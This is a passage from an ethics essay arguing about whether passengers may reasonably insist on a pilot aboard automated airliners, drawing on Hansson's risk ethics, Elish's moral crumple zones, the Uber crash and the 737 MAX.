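Having a pilot aboard does little to ensure that someone can answer for a serious crash, because the pilot usually dies in it. A remote pilot would survive to give evidence. American airlines also employ dispatchers on the ground, who share legal responsibility with the captain for planning each flight and can delay or cancel it.

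Keeping a pilot so that there is someone to blame can also be unfair to the pilot. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the operators of automated systems to the part of a car that crumples to protect the people inside. After an accident, the operators take the blame, which protects the system's reputation. In 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and drained cooling water from the reactor. The operators had no direct gauge of the water level, thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Early newspaper reports blamed human error, although managers had ignored the clogged filters that started the trouble and the control room's design obscured information the operators needed. Elish's other main case is the crash of Air France Flight 447.

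Her argument doesn't make operators blameless. After Uber's test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, prosecutors charged the employee who had been watching television behind the wheel, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment. But they didn't charge Uber, which had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. In the experiment by Mei and colleagues, people who read about an AI "trainee" also put most of the blame on its human supervisor.

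It is reasonable to demand that someone be responsible for a flight, but that person can be on the ground. She needs the information, time and authority to stop a dangerous flight, and companies should be liable when they deny her these. The need for such a person is a strong reason not to give one supervisor so many aircraft that she could not help any of them when several are in trouble at once.

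### Danger that others do not share

Airlines would remove pilots mainly to save money, so their owners would gain from a risk that fell on the passengers. Hansson thinks there is a moral difference between risking your own life to earn a fortune and risking someone else's. Passengers can share that view without believing that fear makes pilots fly better, a claim supported only by weak evidence.

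But having a pilot aboard does not remove the unfairness, because she is an employee and the owners stay on the ground either way. It also puts her life at risk. At one fatal accident per 8 million flights, a pilot who makes 500 flights a year for 30 years has about a 1 in 530 chance of being on a flight that has a fatal accident. If she makes the flight safer, that risk serves a purpose. If a pilotless aircraft were equally safe, passengers who insisted on a crew would be asking two people to risk death so that the passengers felt fairly treated. Pilots choose the job and most want to keep it, which makes the request less troubling, but the risk still wouldn't make anyone safer.

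A better way to meet the objection would be to put the people responsible for a pilotless aircraft on board. Before 1 January 2000, when many people feared that computers would misread the new date, China's aviation authority told the heads of the country's airlines to be in the air that day. An executive can't help fly a pilotless aircraft, but she can pay for another year of testing before she boards it, so sharing the risk would influence decisions about its safety.

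### Being cared about

Some passengers want somebody to care whether they live, as well as a low accident rate. Hansson makes a related objection to standard risk analysis, which adds up harms and benefits without regard to who receives them. He imagines a gas leak in a factory. The manager can send in the only repairman, who has a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Sending the repairman minimises expected deaths, at 0.9 compared with 10 for releasing the gas. Hansson argues that a rational manager may still refuse, because it would be unfair to expose one person to so high a risk.

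A captain with a sick passenger faces a milder version of this choice. She could land at a difficult airport to help him, at slightly greater risk to everyone on board. The passenger would like the decision to come from someone who sees him as more than just one of 180 passengers. Bigman and Gray found a similar preference for human decisions.

A pilot who shares the passengers' danger may not care about them, however. If she lands safely to save her own life, she saves them too, even if she never thinks about them. A remote pilot who struggles to save 150 strangers shows more concern for them, and so does an engineer who spends years preventing a crash that nobody will ever hear about. Wanting to be cared about is therefore a weaker reason to insist on a pilot aboard than wanting a pilot whose own life is at stake.

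If a crewed and an uncrewed aircraft were equally safe, the pilot's motives would not change anyone's chance of arriving, because the accident rate would already reflect any extra effort the pilot made out of care for the passengers. Preferring the crewed aircraft would then be like preferring a kind doctor to an equally skilled cold one, which is reasonable to want and even to pay for. Using the figures in the illustration, a passenger who picks the crewed flight over an uncrewed one that is twice as safe accepts an extra risk of at most 1 in 16 million, about the same as driving five miles in the United States. She could reasonably accept that risk for the comfort of having a pilot, but the crewed flight would still be the less safe choice, and her comfort would not justify banning the uncrewed flight for everyone else.

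### Who agreed to the risk

Unlike passengers, people on the ground can't choose which flights put them at risk. Hansson starts from a right not to have others put you at risk, and then asks when that right can be overridden. If it never could be, nobody could drive through a town. If overriding it required everyone's consent, any resident could veto a neighbour's coal fire. But if it were enough for total benefits to outweigh total risks, an airline could endanger a village for the convenience of travellers who live elsewhere. Hansson concludes that people may expose someone to a risk only as part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. The fairness condition rules out a society in which one class takes most of the risks and gains only slightly from them.

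By this standard, a town could accept pilotless aircraft overhead if its people shared in the cheaper travel and goods, and if planners did not send the trial flights over whichever district was least able to object. Starting with cargo flights avoids putting anyone on board at risk, but the people below then bear all the danger to life, and nobody has asked them whether they accept it. Flying the first ones over the sea or farmland would answer most of this objection.

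Sparrow and Howard's argument is also relevant here because it rests on risks to third parties. If pilotless aircraft were demonstrably safer for people on the ground, those people could complain about crewed flights. Their complaint would be much weaker than a pedestrian's complaint about human drivers, because airliners rarely kill anyone on the ground. Even when Air India Flight 171 crashed in a city, most of the dead were aboard. A passenger who prefers a crewed airliner mostly risks her own life and the lives of the pilots, who have accepted that risk.

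A passenger's consent may not mean much. People who boarded the first Boeing 737 MAX flights had not meaningfully agreed to rely on the flight-control software MCAS, since even the pilots had not heard of it. Passengers could choose a pilotless flight only if the airline told them it was pilotless before they paid and a crewed flight was also available. Cheap pilotless flights might replace crewed ones on many routes.

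### Error or a demand for evidence

Hansson gives a good example of how a cautious person can seem inconsistent without being so. A man checks a revolver carefully and says he knows it is empty, but refuses to let someone point it at his head and pull the trigger. He is right to refuse, because he needs stronger grounds for risking his life than for putting the gun away. A passenger can likewise believe that an autopilot works and still refuse to fly without a pilot. Hansson adds that experts sometimes make mistakes, and that for everyone else the chance of such a mistake may be the largest part of the risk. The passengers who died on the 737 MAX had relied on experts who were wrong about both the software and the pilots.

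Caution justifies a preference for human pilots only in someone who doubts both the pilot and the software. Someone who imagines every way software could fail, but never a pilot who is asleep, confused or suicidal, is not being cautious. Nor is someone who wants a pilot to land by eye when the fog is too thick to do so safely.

News coverage makes this kind of lopsided doubt more likely, as the polls after the Uber crash suggest. *Psychological roadblocks to the adoption of self-driving vehicles* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2017) explains that people judge a risk by how easily examples come to mind, so heavily reported crashes make driverless cars seem more dangerous than they are. The paper suggests that governments could respond with "fear placebos", inexpensive and visible gestures that calm people without holding back the technology. It also argues that people die for every day of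 delay, which is a fair point about cars that have been shown to be safer, but not about cars that haven't been tested enough. Keeping a pilot in the cockpit with no useful work to do would be an expensive placebo that put the pilot's life at risk.

A passenger can tell which kind of doubt she has by asking what safety record would change her mind. If she would board after tens of millions of uneventful cargo flights, she wants evidence that nobody can currently give her. Most of the people who refused in the Kingston survey seem to have been in this position. If no record would persuade her, she is objecting on other grounds, such as wanting to be cared for, and she should say so when regulators ask. Presenting this objection as a fear of crashes may help to keep a safer system from people who would have used it. Lundgren, Hansson and Belin (2021), in *Self-Driving Vehicles*, warn that low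 tolerance for driverless accidents could delay systems that would greatly reduce the risk.

Some people refuse to ride in a Waymo because they think it is more likely to injure them than the average driver, but the company's record on the mapped streets of Phoenix already contradicts that belief. Refusing to ride in one through freeway roadworks, however, is consistent with the state of California's position.
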